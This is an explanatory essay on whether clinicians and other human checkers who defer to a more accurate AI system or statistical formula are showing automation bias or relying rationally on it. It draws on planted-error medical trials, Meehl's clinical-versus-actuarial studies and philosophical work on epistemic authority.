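# Whether deferring to accurate AI is a bias or rational reliance

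## What the dispute is about

Automation bias is excessive reliance on an automated aid, such as an autopilot, an alarm or a diagnostic program. Psychologists documented it early on in aviation and now apply the term to people who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI). The usual evidence for it is that people accept wrong answers from the machine. But some of these machines are right more often than their users, and anyone who follows a more accurate adviser will sometimes accept its mistakes. Psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether this reliance is biased or rational.

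In an invented example, a doctor sees a patient with a scaly rash that is either eczema or a fungal infection. A steroid cream treats eczema but tends to make a fungal infection spread. An antifungal cream does nothing for eczema, which then gets worse. In this example, either mistake would do about the same harm. The doctor leans towards fungus, but a diagnostic system, given a photograph, returns "eczema". On patients like this one, the system has been right 90 times in 100 and the doctor, working alone, 80 times. The doctor could examine a skin scraping under a microscope, but the waiting room is full, so the patient goes home with the steroid. Two weeks later the rash has doubled in size and turns out to be fungal. The dispute is about whether the doctor was biased or unlucky.

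If every such patient has one of the two conditions, then whenever the doctor and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. The patients on whom they agree add equally to both scores, so the system's lead of ten comes entirely from the disagreements. Suppose they disagree on 20 patients in 100. The system is then right on 15 of them and the doctor on 5. A doctor who always defers to the system makes 10 mistakes per hundred patients instead of 20, but those 10 include five patients, among them the one with the spreading rash, whom the doctor would have treated correctly alone.

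### What the term covers

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research with NASA on how people work with automated flight systems. They used it to mean relying on automated cues as a shortcut instead of watchfully searching for information. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error, like the one the doctor with the steroid cream made, happens when people follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

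In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley supplied a second pair of terms that researchers still use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they traced much of it to false alarms. Writers on AI also use the term automation neglect for giving an AI's output too little weight relative to one's own judgment. All these terms presuppose that there is a right amount of reliance and that people can rely too much or too little.

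"Automation bias" can mean either accepting a machine's output without looking at other evidence or giving the output more weight than it deserves. The European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, combines the two meanings. Its Article 14 describes the bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). A doctor who accepts a system's diagnosis without looking at the patient's rash relies automatically, but it is less clear that the doctor over-relies if the diagnosis deserves nearly all the weight anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is closer to the second meaning, describing people who rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

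Skitka's experiments bear on which description is right. Eighty students responded to 100 events in a flight simulation, and half the students had an aid that prompted them. The experimenters made the aid miss six events and give a wrong instruction on six others. The participants knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges could not. Those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for those without it, and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid worked. Someone who carried out every prompt perfectly and never checked a gauge would have scored 88.

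In later studies, Skitka told participants how reliable the computer and the gauges were and had them choose which to follow. In an aircraft scenario, they tended to follow whichever was more reliable. In a nuclear power plant scenario, the average preference was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), but individuals were spread evenly along the scale, so some strongly preferred one source. Skitka inferred that people in the simulator had mostly not looked at the gauges, rather than looked and discounted what they saw. The participants in these later studies were students answering hypothetical questions, but if the inference holds, the commission errors in the simulator come from where people direct their attention, and a definition based on discounting evidence misdescribes them.

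### What "more accurate" can mean

The comparison of 90 with 80 uses the share of correct answers. This is the most natural measure of which is "more accurate", but often a poor one, because it lumps together different kinds of mistakes. A fuller description separately gives how often the system misses a disease that is present and how often it reports one that is absent.

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no, and for these, accuracy can also mean calibration. A system is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it assigns a 70 percent chance of disease, about 70 in 100 have it. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the difference with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour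 is to be malignant. They tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. When they compared a woman who had a malignant tumour with one who did not, the model had given the first woman the higher probability 91 percent of the time. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, that figure would stay the same, but a surgeon who took the new numbers at face value would advise even a woman at extreme risk against the more extensive operation.

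The dispute is also about how much harm each kind of error does. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues cite a common recommendation that surgeons perform the extensive operation when the estimated probability of malignancy is 10 percent or higher. This threshold implies that treating a cancer properly does nine times as much good as an unnecessary operation does harm. Clinicians consulted from different countries considered thresholds from 5 to 40 percent reasonable.

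The weight given to each kind of error can determine who is the better judge. In a hypothetical group of 100 women, half have cancer. A system misses 8 cancers and raises 2 false alarms, so it is right 90 times. A doctor misses 1 cancer and raises 19 false alarms, and is right 80 times. If a missed cancer counts as nine unnecessary operations, the doctor is much safer despite being less accurate, with errors adding up to 28 units of harm (9 + 19) against the system's 74 (8 × 9 + 2). At the 40 percent threshold, a missed cancer counts as only one and a half unnecessary operations, and the system does less harm, with 14 units against the doctor's 20.5. Both weightings lie within the range the clinicians gave. So even when the AI is right more often, whom to follow remains an open question until someone specifies how much harm each kind of error does.

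Even a full set of error rates does not give the probability that the AI's answer about a particular patient is correct, because that also depends on how common the condition is. *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2026) treats over-reliance as confusing error rates with this probability.

### Error, bias and bad luck

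A single wrong answer is an error, but a bias requires a pattern. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias*, defines bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or standard of correctness. He distinguishes a neutral sense of the word, as in a biased coin, from a pejorative one, as in a biased referee. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is biased, but one whose readings vary randomly by up to a kilogram around the true weight is not, even though it is wrong nearly every day.

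The steroid prescription alone therefore cannot show that the doctor is biased. Laux and Ruschemeier make the same point about court cases, which may depend on a single failure of oversight. They argue that one decision will rarely prove automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many data points. They add that calling a decision biased requires knowing what the unbiased answer would have been.

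More data would not settle the matter either without a standard to judge the doctor against. Suppose the doctor defers on all hundred patients. One common measure counts the cases in which a correct first judgment gives way to a wrong output from the system. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, takes this measure from an earlier review. The measure is attractive because it separates the system's influence from other failings. By this count the doctor goes wrong five times, always by following the system, which looks systematic. The count leaves out the fifteen cases in which deferring corrected the doctor's own mistake. Always deferring departs regularly from the standard "be right every time", but it does not depart from "use whichever available method gives the fewest mistakes" if the only methods available are the doctor's eye and the system. *What Does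 It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) accordingly stresses the importance of a model of optimal behaviour for measuring bias.

The quality of a decision is separate from its outcome, which also depends on luck. A decision is good if it makes sensible use of what the person knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. A doctor who overrides the system's recommendation on a whim and turns out to be right has made a bad decision with a good outcome. In the rash case, the doctor made two decisions, which may deserve different verdicts. The first was which diagnosis to choose. Given only a hunch and the system's output, eczema was the better choice, at odds of about three to one. The second was whether to make a diagnosis without first using the microscope down the corridor. Whether that was sensible depends on how long the test takes, how reliable it is and who else is waiting.

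### Where the positions part

People defend three positions on the case. The first is that the doctor showed a bias, because accepting a machine's answer without checking it against the available evidence is a failure of judgment even when the machine is usually right. The second is that the doctor acted well, because deferring to a more reliable source is the policy that gets the most answers right. The third is that the charge of bias is unproven, because it depends on a standard of correct reliance that nobody has justified.

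Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, come close to the first position. They grant that people who follow every suggestion of a highly accurate system may perform better, but deny that this is appropriate reliance, because such people are merely complying. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains the reasoning behind the second position, which is that any half-measure, such as balancing the authority's answer against one's own evidence, risks lowering accuracy. Lange rejects this position in favour of one that gives the user's own reasons some weight. On the third position, researchers should work out the best behaviour before judging people. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for operators in a flight simulation by rating how well they divide their attention. This approach can still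 find fault with people's behaviour, since the model, applied to earlier data, rated monitoring as worse among people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable.

Part of the disagreement is factual. It matters how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the checker (the person who may accept or override its output), and its overall score alone doesn't show this. It also matters whether checkers can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. If they can't, their overrides will discard more right answers than wrong ones. Other open questions are how much time and effort a second look takes, and whether the AI's score on test cases holds for the current patient. It isn't obvious whether practitioners defer too much or too little, since experts may ignore good advice as readily as they accept bad advice. Some effects are slow to appear. Lange worries that people who stop exercising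 their own judgment will lose it, and that loss would not show up in a tally of this year's diagnoses.

People could settle all of that and still disagree about values. They might disagree about whether to judge the doctor at the case level, by the merits of this one prescription, or at the policy level, by the results of the doctor's rule over many patients. They might also disagree about whether deliberate deference can be overreliance at all. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds broad agreement among researchers that overreliance is typically unintentional and arises from misaligned trust or expectations. That description is a poor fit for a doctor who knows the figures, expects ten mistakes in a hundred and defers on purpose.

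The correct answer is also disputed in some tasks. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats a group's selection rate as fair if it is at least 80 percent of the best-placed group's rate. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the ratio is 75 percent and the system fails its provider's test. An employer may still judge the same shortlist fair, and European discrimination law need not match either standard. It is therefore unclear whether an overseer who accepts the shortlist has accepted an error.

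Finally, a society may want human judgment for reasons other than accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that one can read the AI Act this way. It contains a warning to overseers against trusting the machine too much but none against trusting it too little, which may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to keep the power to decide with humans. They also note that overseers who overcorrect would harm the organisations that use the systems and the people affected by the decisions.

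## The case for calling it a bias

People who say that the doctor with the steroid cream was biased are judging how the doctor reached the diagnosis, which is also the test in Mosier and Skitka's definition. The system's good record therefore does not excuse the doctor, who relied on the output instead of looking. This harms the patients whose rashes would have shown that the output was wrong.

A reliability figure is an average over many patients, and the doctor usually knows more about the patient in the room than the average contains. When the doctor and the system disagree, the odds are three to one that the system is right. Suppose the doctor then notices that the rash has a raised, ring-shaped edge, and that among such patients this edge is ten times as common with a fungus as with eczema. The odds are now ten to three in favour of fungus, or about 77 percent. A doctor who sees the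 ring and still prescribes the steroid is choosing the less likely diagnosis, even after giving the system full credit for its record. (This assumes that the doctor's first hunch did not already rest on the ring. If it did, the three-to-one record would already take the ring into account.)

The argument does not require the doctor to examine every scraping under the microscope. Looking for more evidence takes time, and the AI's good record is a fair reason to spend less time on it, though how much less is disputed. Using evidence the doctor has already seen takes almost no time. The most defensible version of the view is therefore that the AI's reliability can excuse a doctor for not looking further, up to a point, but not for ignoring visible evidence that contradicts the AI.

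Another argument is that deference defeats the purpose of having a checker. Managers who have a doctor confirm each diagnosis expect two opinions. If the doctor confirms whatever the system returns, they get only the system's opinion, and the doctor's signature doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The medical article *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent of cases patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. Clinicians rejected the other three quarters of the readings, so the tracings must usually have held enough information to expose the mistake.

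### What happens when researchers plant errors

A reliable AI system makes few mistakes, so researchers studying how people respond to mistakes usually run planted-error trials. They deliberately make some of the AI's advice wrong and count how often people follow the wrong advice.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier trial of this kind, run in 2022 and 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause in each case. They assessed two patients without AI, and 73.0 percent of these judgments were right. Compared with this baseline, their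 accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher on three patients for whom they saw a standard model's predictions, and 11.3 points lower on three for whom they saw predictions from systematically biased models. One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

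Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Their trial, published in *NEJM AI* and earlier as the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave each physician 75 minutes for six written cases. The physicians could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of each group consulted the recommendations, NEJM Clinician reports. The graders did not know who had received which advice. They scored the candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the proposed next steps, according to the trial's pre-registration,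 Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025). Physicians given the flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent, against 84.9 percent for the others. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1 and 90.5 percent.

Dratsch and colleagues found much larger differences among 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls theirs the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a grade for how suspicious each image looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

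### What a drop in accuracy can prove

These losses are large, but someone who relied on the advice to exactly the right degree would also do worse when it was wrong. Both groups in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had AI advice, so the difference between them measures how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. Only physicians who ignored the recommendations could be expected to show no difference, and they would have gained nothing from the good ones.

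The mammogram figures have the same problem. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, the inexperienced readers' two scores combine to about 62 percent correct over the 40 images, and the very experienced readers' to about 71 percent. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70 percent, so the inexperienced readers, whom wrong suggestions misled most often, would have done better in this trial by always deferring. A steep fall in accuracy on the wrong suggestions therefore cannot by itself show that people deferred too much, though this does not justify copying suggestions without examining the mammograms.

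A fair count includes the gains from good advice. Jabbour and colleagues' trial allows such a count because it has a baseline without AI. Taking the gain of 2.9 points and the loss of 11.3 at face value, clinicians' accuracy improves overall if fewer than about one case in five comes from a biased model. In the trial, half the AI-assisted cases came from one. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study that also measured both gains and losses. Nearly 800 people used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among laypeople, the explanations improved diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. If those two figures are comparable, laypeople gain overall once the AI is right more than about 62 percent of the time. Physicians did not show this pattern.

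Planted errors also make participants' trust wrong by design. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) told people judging heart sounds that an AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then gave them 40 cases, of which the AI got 20 right. The Lahore pre-registration lists the flawed advice as a hidden part of the intervention, and half of the recommendations given to the physicians who received that advice were wrong. In the mammogram study, researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust that the next 40 did not deserve. A bank teller who only glances at each note because forgeries are very rare has a sensible routine. If an experimenter secretly fills half the drawer with good forgeries, the teller will accept many of them, but we can learn very little about the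 routine from how many. Researchers gave the participants in these trials false beliefs about the AI, and a false belief acquired that way isn't a bias.

One reply is that the deception is realistic, because a system may do worse in a given hospital than in its maker's tests without the doctors there hearing about it. That is a good reason to worry about patients, and planted-error trials are useful for estimating the harm a faulty system could do. But a reasonable inference from bad information is still reasonable, even if the deception is realistic. A trial shows bias only if people keep trusting the system after they have received good evidence against it.

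Some of the misplaced trust also goes away when people get more useful information. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) draws on a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, the most common approach, did not improve decisions. Reporting its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. This information should have made no difference if people simply obeyed machines. It seems that many people would override the AI's mistakes if they had some way to spot them.

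It is harder to establish whether participants could have caught the planted errors. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes them as subtle but says that trained doctors should be able to identify them. This is only the designers' expectation, because the trial had no unaided group to show how many of these physicians would have solved the same three cases alone. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians without AI were wrong in 27 percent of their judgments, so the evidence they had was often far from decisive. A physician who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis but would have missed the right one anyway has not ignored a visible contradiction.

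### Following advice against the evidence

In some experiments, people had contrary evidence in front of them that should have been enough. Skitka's flight simulator experiment nearly fits this description, but if the students mostly didn't look at their gauges, their errors came from failing to seek evidence. Showing that people ignore evidence they have already seen requires a different kind of case.

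In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, about half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which are X-rays with coloured areas marking the parts of the image that most influenced the model. In an example that the University of Michigan published, the colours for a biased model lay over the collarbones, ribs and vertebrae, because the model was really estimating the patient's age from features such as bone density. Such a heatmap indicates that the prediction has little to do with the lungs and so deserves almost no weight, though it doesn't prove that the patient has no pneumonia. A clinician who drew that conclusion would fall back on unaided judgment and be right about 73 percent of the time. Clinicians who saw biased predictions with heatmaps were right about 64 percent of the time, which was not significantly more often than those who saw the biased predictions alone.

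Sarah Jabbour told MDedge (*Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*) that the team had made the warning signs obvious and had expected participants to notice them. This result withstands the objection about false beliefs, because the clinicians had a patient-specific reason to set aside whatever they thought of the model's average accuracy. Its weakness is that a heatmap only contradicts a prediction for someone who knows how to read one. Jabbour also said that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating, and some participants may not have known what the colours on the X-ray meant.

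*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with the same invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned at once whether the patient had recovered, an outcome that takes no special training to recognize. The physicians were not told how reliable the classification was. It was worthless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

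In the first experiment, 70 percent of the fictitious patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. Physicians gave it to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the "low-sensitivity" patients. They later rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving average ratings of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer was 50 for both. The labels harmed the "low-sensitivity" patients, since the average physician withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30, which meant about seven fewer recoveries than if all 30 had received it.

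However, the evidence in this experiment was easy to misread. Because physicians treated the two groups differently, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, against 14 of the others, so a rough tally would have seemed to confirm the labels. To find the error, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate.

The second experiment avoided this problem. The drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it, so even a rough tally would show about 21 recoveries in each patient group. On average, physicians treated about 35 patients, of whom about 24 recovered, and left about 25 untreated, of whom about 18 recovered. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but physicians gave the drug 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

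No false reliability figure can explain that result, and the contrary evidence appeared on the screen 60 times. It is the best evidence in any of these trials that people keep trusting a classification after the evidence contradicts it. But the result combines two separate errors. The first, believing that a useless drug works, is a familiar mistake about diseases that often clear up without treatment, and the AI need not have caused it. The second is the effect of the AI's label, which is the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings. Even that gap may have little to do with automation, since the team had found the same pattern in an earlier study of the general public that did not explicitly present the labels as coming from an AI.

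Vinas and colleagues also urge caution about applying the results to clinics. The task was artificial, and the physicians had none of the patient history they would normally use. They probably assumed that someone had validated the classification, and most doctors learn not to challenge established protocols without a strong reason. That habit is sensible in ordinary work, but it better explains why the physicians trusted the labels at first than why 60 outcomes did so little to change their minds.

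### Failing to notice that the aid has got worse

A checker may have good reason to trust a system at first but err by not noticing when it deteriorates. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with 48 participants who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Of these participants, 37.5 percent were final-year medical students, and most of the rest were junior doctors practising under supervision. The 40 sounds came in four blocks of ten, and the AI was right on 90 percent of the first block, 60 percent of the second, 50 percent of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

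Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every answer from the AI was wrong, so a correct answer meant disagreeing with it. Participants did that more than half the time, so they weren't following it blindly. But half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which provides a baseline that many trials lack. Unaided accuracy stayed roughly level throughout, and from the second block on, accuracy with the AI was lower, so participants were giving up correct answers of their own.

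Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 did.

The described procedure does not include telling participants the right answers, but frequent disagreement with the AI was a clue that its accuracy had fallen. Suppose a physician working alone classifies 80 percent of the sounds correctly, and the AI's errors are independent of the physician's. If the AI is 96 percent accurate, the two will disagree on about two sounds in ten. In the last block, they disagree whenever the physician is right, which is about eight times in ten. If the AI were still 96 percent accurate, eight or more disagreements would occur in only about two blocks in 10,000.

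Participants couldn't tell from a disagreement alone whether they or the AI were wrong, though, and many seem to have blamed themselves. Those who answered first lost confidence in their own first answers, although their accuracy did not fall, and they lost it sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led physicians to question their own judgment instead of the system. For some this was reasonable at the start, since 46 percent of the participants reported no professional experience, but it became less reasonable as the disagreements accumulated. Even a physician who was only guessing would disagree with the AI on an average of about five sounds in a block of ten, and on eight or more in only about one block in 18.

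So the failure to notice is good evidence of bias, even though the 96 percent figure was misleading. The figure justified the participants' trust at first, but by the last block they had seen enough to doubt it. The case would be stronger with a more realistic fault, since a drop to zero within 40 sounds is unusual. The mismatched pictures also appeared at the same time as the drop, so it is unclear which of the two produced the results in the final block.

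The trial is also a problem for the definition of bias as a failure to look at the evidence. The researchers had expected that making people commit to an answer first would protect them, because the AI's output could then no longer replace their own search. It did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block people who had answered first were less accurate than those who had not (52 percent against 65). They had listened to the recording and formed a view, but then gave the AI's answer too much weight and abandoned their own. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, who saw every outcome, made the same kind of mistake, and a rule that only requires checkers to look at the evidence would not have prevented it.

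Giving the AI's answers less weight on every sound would not have solved the problem either. In the first block, the AI was right on nine of the ten sounds and the participants were right on about eight, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

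## The case for deference as a policy

Defenders of deference judge the doctor's rule of always accepting the system's diagnosis, rather than the one prescription. The rule halves the doctor's mistakes, but the misdiagnosis of the patient whose rash spread is one of those that remain. Defenders regret that mistake but would keep the rule, since a rule that would have saved this patient might have harmed more of the others. Psychologists developed this argument in the mid-twentieth century, when the "machine" was usually a table of past cases or a sum that anyone could do by hand.

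### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether professionals or formulas better predict what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out the conditions of Meehl's comparison. The question must have a short list of possible answers. Both the professional and the formula use the same data, which a person may have to observe and record first. The formula is a fixed procedure that a computer could carry out, while the professional may combine the data in any way. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

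The earliest comparison Meehl found came from Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner on 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, with one point for each favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the tally with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men the tally marked as likely violators, 51 percent violated parole, compared with 30 percent of those marked by one psychiatrist and 51 percent of those marked by the other. The tally classified every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided.

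Narrow wins like this are typical. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They called a result decisive if the gap was at least as large as 60 percent correct against 50. The formula won 64 studies, the professionals won 8, and 64 were roughly ties. In most studies the professionals had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more than they did. The eight studies the professionals won had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the professionals' extra information. The professionals' experience and training made almost no difference. A later review of 48 predictions, which Recht also reports, favoured statistical methods in 52 percent and clinical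 judgment in 10 percent.

Grove and Meehl's studies do not show that formulas are usually much better, because nearly half were ties. Grove and Meehl think it fair to count ties for the formula because it costs less, but that does not make it more accurate. A formula can also beat human judgment and still predict poorly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Interviewers' ratings of the prisoners had a correlation of at most 0.06 with what happened in the following year, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts from the prisoners' records had a correlation of 0.22. Following the formula would still have led to a great many mistakes, though fewer than following the interviewers.

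### Why the formula wins

Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success. Sort people into groups whose recorded data are identical. In each group, let *q* be the share who go on to reoffend, let *p* be the prediction, and let *S* be the score for a prediction given what happened (1 for reoffending, 0 for not). The group's average score is then

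*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0),

and the overall score is the average across groups, weighted by their size. The forecaster controls only *p*. The best *p* therefore depends on *q* and on the scoring method, and on nothing else. If the score is simply the share of correct answers, the best policy is to give every member of a group whichever answer is true of most of them.

Suppose that 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. Predicting "no" for everyone guarantees 30 mistakes, but trying to pick out the reoffenders produces more on average. Because the records are identical, a forecaster who predicts "yes" for 30 people can only guess which 30. On average, 9 of the "yes" predictions and 49 of the 70 "no" predictions will be correct, for a total of 58, compared with 70 from predicting "no" for everyone.

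The derivation shows that nobody can beat the best possible rule using the same data. A real formula may fall short of that rule, because it has to estimate *q* from past cases, and those estimates go wrong when the new cases differ from the old ones. The evidence that a particular formula beats a particular professional therefore has to come from the 136 studies. The derivation also doesn't cover a professional with extra facts, who can distinguish cases that the formula groups together.

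Other research helps explain why real formulas do so well. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, Bishop and Trout describe an experiment by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg built a formula to imitate each psychologist's judgments, and in 26 of the 29 cases the formula was more accurate than the psychologist. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan later found that formulas with randomly chosen weights also beat experts, provided that each fact counted in the right direction. The formulas' accuracy seems to come mostly from using relevant facts and adding them up the same way every time. Bishop and Trout think it too flattering to say that psychologists have a sound method and merely apply it less consistently than a formula does.

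Researchers can split an expert's judgments into a part that a simple weighted sum reproduces, a steady remainder that might reflect intuition, and random variation. Dawes and colleagues report that only the first part has consistently been related to the truth. If the same holds for a person checking an AI system, then an override discards the useful part of that person's judgment and relies on the rest.

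### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the standard objection. Suppose an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Broken legs are too rare for a sensible table to include. Professionals who dislike formulas say that such cases are common in their work.

In an invented example, the rule "Glotz will go" is right on 90 of 100 Fridays. On two of the ten Fridays when Glotz stays home, the reason is a broken leg, so a friend who follows the rule except when there is a broken leg is right 92 times. But the friend also overrides the rule on ten other Fridays, when Glotz looks tired. Tiredness is real evidence, since Glotz stays home on two of those ten Fridays, twice the usual rate. Even so, the friend gains two correct answers and loses eight, and finishes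 with 86. On each of those ten Fridays, the friend could have given a true and relevant reason for the override, but it was too weak to justify overriding a rule that is right 90 percent of the time.

Bishop and Trout conclude from several experiments that people given an accurate rule tend to find too many exceptions to it. In one experiment, which Dawes and colleagues describe, researchers asked people which of the candidates had won a baseball award and told them, correctly, that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70 percent of the time. Using this rule on every question would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers had tested people's use of such rules in only a few settings.

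A bad exception is hard to spot when a case is judged alone. When Dawes helped run graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, the department planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Dawes told the committee that the screening had begun, but secretly passed along any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have some special strength. No one on the committee noticed or rated any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was another applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength and better scores. An admissions officer reading only the weaker file would have seen a good reason to make an exception, but not the stronger competitor.

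Experience rarely corrects people's trust in their own judgment. An employer who relies on interviews sees how the people hired perform but not how the rejected candidates would have performed, so the employer can't tell whether the interviews picked the better candidates. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In a study that Bishop and Trout cite, people who put the odds that their answer was correct at 100 to 1 were correct 73 percent of the time.

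Meehl's answer to the clinician who says "this one is different" was to count how often the clinician is right when saying so. If that rate is still below the actuarial table's, the clinician should follow the table. The book closes with the words "always the actuary will have the final word." The same need for counting applies to the ring-shaped edge that seemed to show the doctor was biased. The ring outweighed the system's record only because it was ten times as common with fungus as with eczema. If it were only twice as common, eczema would still be the better diagnosis, at three to two. A doctor can't tell whether the ratio is ten or two by looking at a ring, so someone has to have counted the cases.

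A well-tested theory can sometimes do the same job as counting. Bishop and Trout describe a psychologist with a formula for predicting whether child abusers will offend again, who agreed that one should correct it if it gives some chance of reoffending to a man who has died. They think experts can sometimes improve on a formula when science explains why it works, as with a rule for judging how far a prostate cancer has spread. Some doctors have also beaten formulas by examining patients. Dawes and colleagues cite an intensive care specialist who had seen the patients as well as their charts, and who predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. They add that a newer version of the system then did better than such judgments. On this view, exceptions that improve predictions should be built into later versions of the formula.

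### Replacing one's own reasons

Philosophers have a closely related debate about authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on, rather than being weighed alongside them. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from actions to beliefs. On her view, if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out for myself, that person's belief should replace my own reasons on the question. Philosophers usually call this view preemption.

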